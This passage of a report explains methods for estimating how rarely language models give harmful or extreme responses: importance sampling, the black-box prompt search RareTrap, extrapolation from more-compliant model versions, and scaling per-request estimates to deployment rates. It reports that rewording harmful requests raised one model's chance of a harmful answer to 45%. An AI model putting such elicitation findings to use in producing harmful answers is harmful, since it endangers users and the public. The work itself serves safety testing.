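| Category | Harmful answers | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, Liu and colleagues' method | Expected error, ordinary sampling |
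|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

This test therefore gives little reason to prefer either method to ordinary sampling when harm is this common. The "true" rates are also uncertain because they come from 10,000 ordinary samples. For illegal goods, those samples include only about 25 harmful answers, which gives the estimated rate a relative standard deviation of 20%.

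Liu and colleagues also tested a tiny story-writing model on a rarer event, toxic text with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version of their method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. They report a higher standard deviation for Angell and colleagues' method than for ordinary sampling. The gain of 10 to 20 times may therefore depend heavily on the model and the request, although Liu and colleagues developed a competing method.

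A sampling distribution can also become outdated when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic text after drawing the samples, which made toxic text about seven times as common. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58% because its samples rarely included the texts newly counted as toxic. The error of one version of Liu and colleagues' method fell from 4% to 1%. A developer that revises its rule for harmful content should therefore draw new samples if the old ones came from a model designed for the previous rule.

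### Testing a model through its API

The methods above look for rare answers to a fixed request. A failure can also be rare because few requests trigger it, a distinction that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws in its review of earlier work. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for these rare requests using a method called RareTrap. It needs only the model's responses, so outsiders can use it through an API.

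RareTrap starts with synthetic prompts drawn from a fixed distribution and scores how severe each response is. It keeps the most severe tenth, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. The probability of the final event is the product of the probabilities at each stage:

P(event) = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 | stage 1) · … · P(event | last stage).

If three stages each keep a tenth and 30% of the final group shows the behaviour, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

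Eshra and colleagues tested RareTrap on extremely long and repetitive responses rather than harmful content. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they used 3,700 queries to estimate that 3.4 in 10,000 prompts led to a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of queries would find about one such response. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%. They also applied RareTrap to ten open models. In four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the interval from ordinary sampling, but they don't claim to have validated the method for much rarer events.

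The estimates depend on the synthetic prompts. Changing how RareTrap generated them changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and Claude's safety filter initially blocked 73% of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that their results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. Response length is such a score, but a label that only marks answers as harmful or harmless cannot guide the search.

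### Extrapolating from more frequent failures

A developer can also measure a failure in versions of the model where it is more common, then extend the trend to the original. Suppose three versions, each one step closer to the original, comply with a request in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts. If the original is two steps beyond the third version and the trend continues, it complies once in 100,000 attempts.

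A test of this approach in May 2026 used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and harmful requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. Extrapolation identified which requests the model would fulfil at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as ordinary sampling did, while using up to 30 times fewer answers. The result shows that extrapolation can sort requests by risk, but not that its estimated probabilities are accurate.

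The trend also might not extend to the original model. If the more harmful versions mostly fail in one way and the original mostly fails in another, the extrapolated rate covers only the first kind of failure.

### From one request to a deployment rate

As with benchmark results, the developer needs to know how often users send each request to turn estimates for individual requests, however accurate, into an overall harmful-output rate.

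Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer, so it is especially important to know how often each wording occurs. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 2 in 10,000 to 45%. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 dangerous ones. Of these, 990 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the other 10, which are worded unusually, each have a 45% chance. The expected rate is then 4.6 harmful answers per million requests, and the 10 unusually worded requests account for 98% of it.

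Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst request that a deployed model would receive. If *F*(τ) is the share of requests with a probability of harm no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of *n* requests exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of requests exceed the threshold, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Predictions based on 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests were close to the results for the other 70%. However, the split was random, so both groups presumably contained rewordings of most of the original requests. Real users may ask for things that appear in neither group. The predictions are also for the single riskiest request, not the average over all traffic.

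To estimate that average, a developer can take dangerous requests from a representative log and sample many answers to each offline. Suppose dangerous requests make up 0.1% of traffic and a very safe model complies with each one with probability 1 in 10,000, which gives 0.1 harmful outputs per million requests. To see 25 harmful outputs, the developer would need 250 million conversations of ordinary traffic, but only 250,000 answers if it sampled from dangerous requests alone. A sampling model would reduce this to between 12,500 and 25,000 answers, if the gain of 10 to 20 times held. The developer would still need the log to estimate the share of requests that are dangerous, but a million conversations are enough to estimate it to within about 3% of its true value, provided that the developer can recognise dangerous requests.
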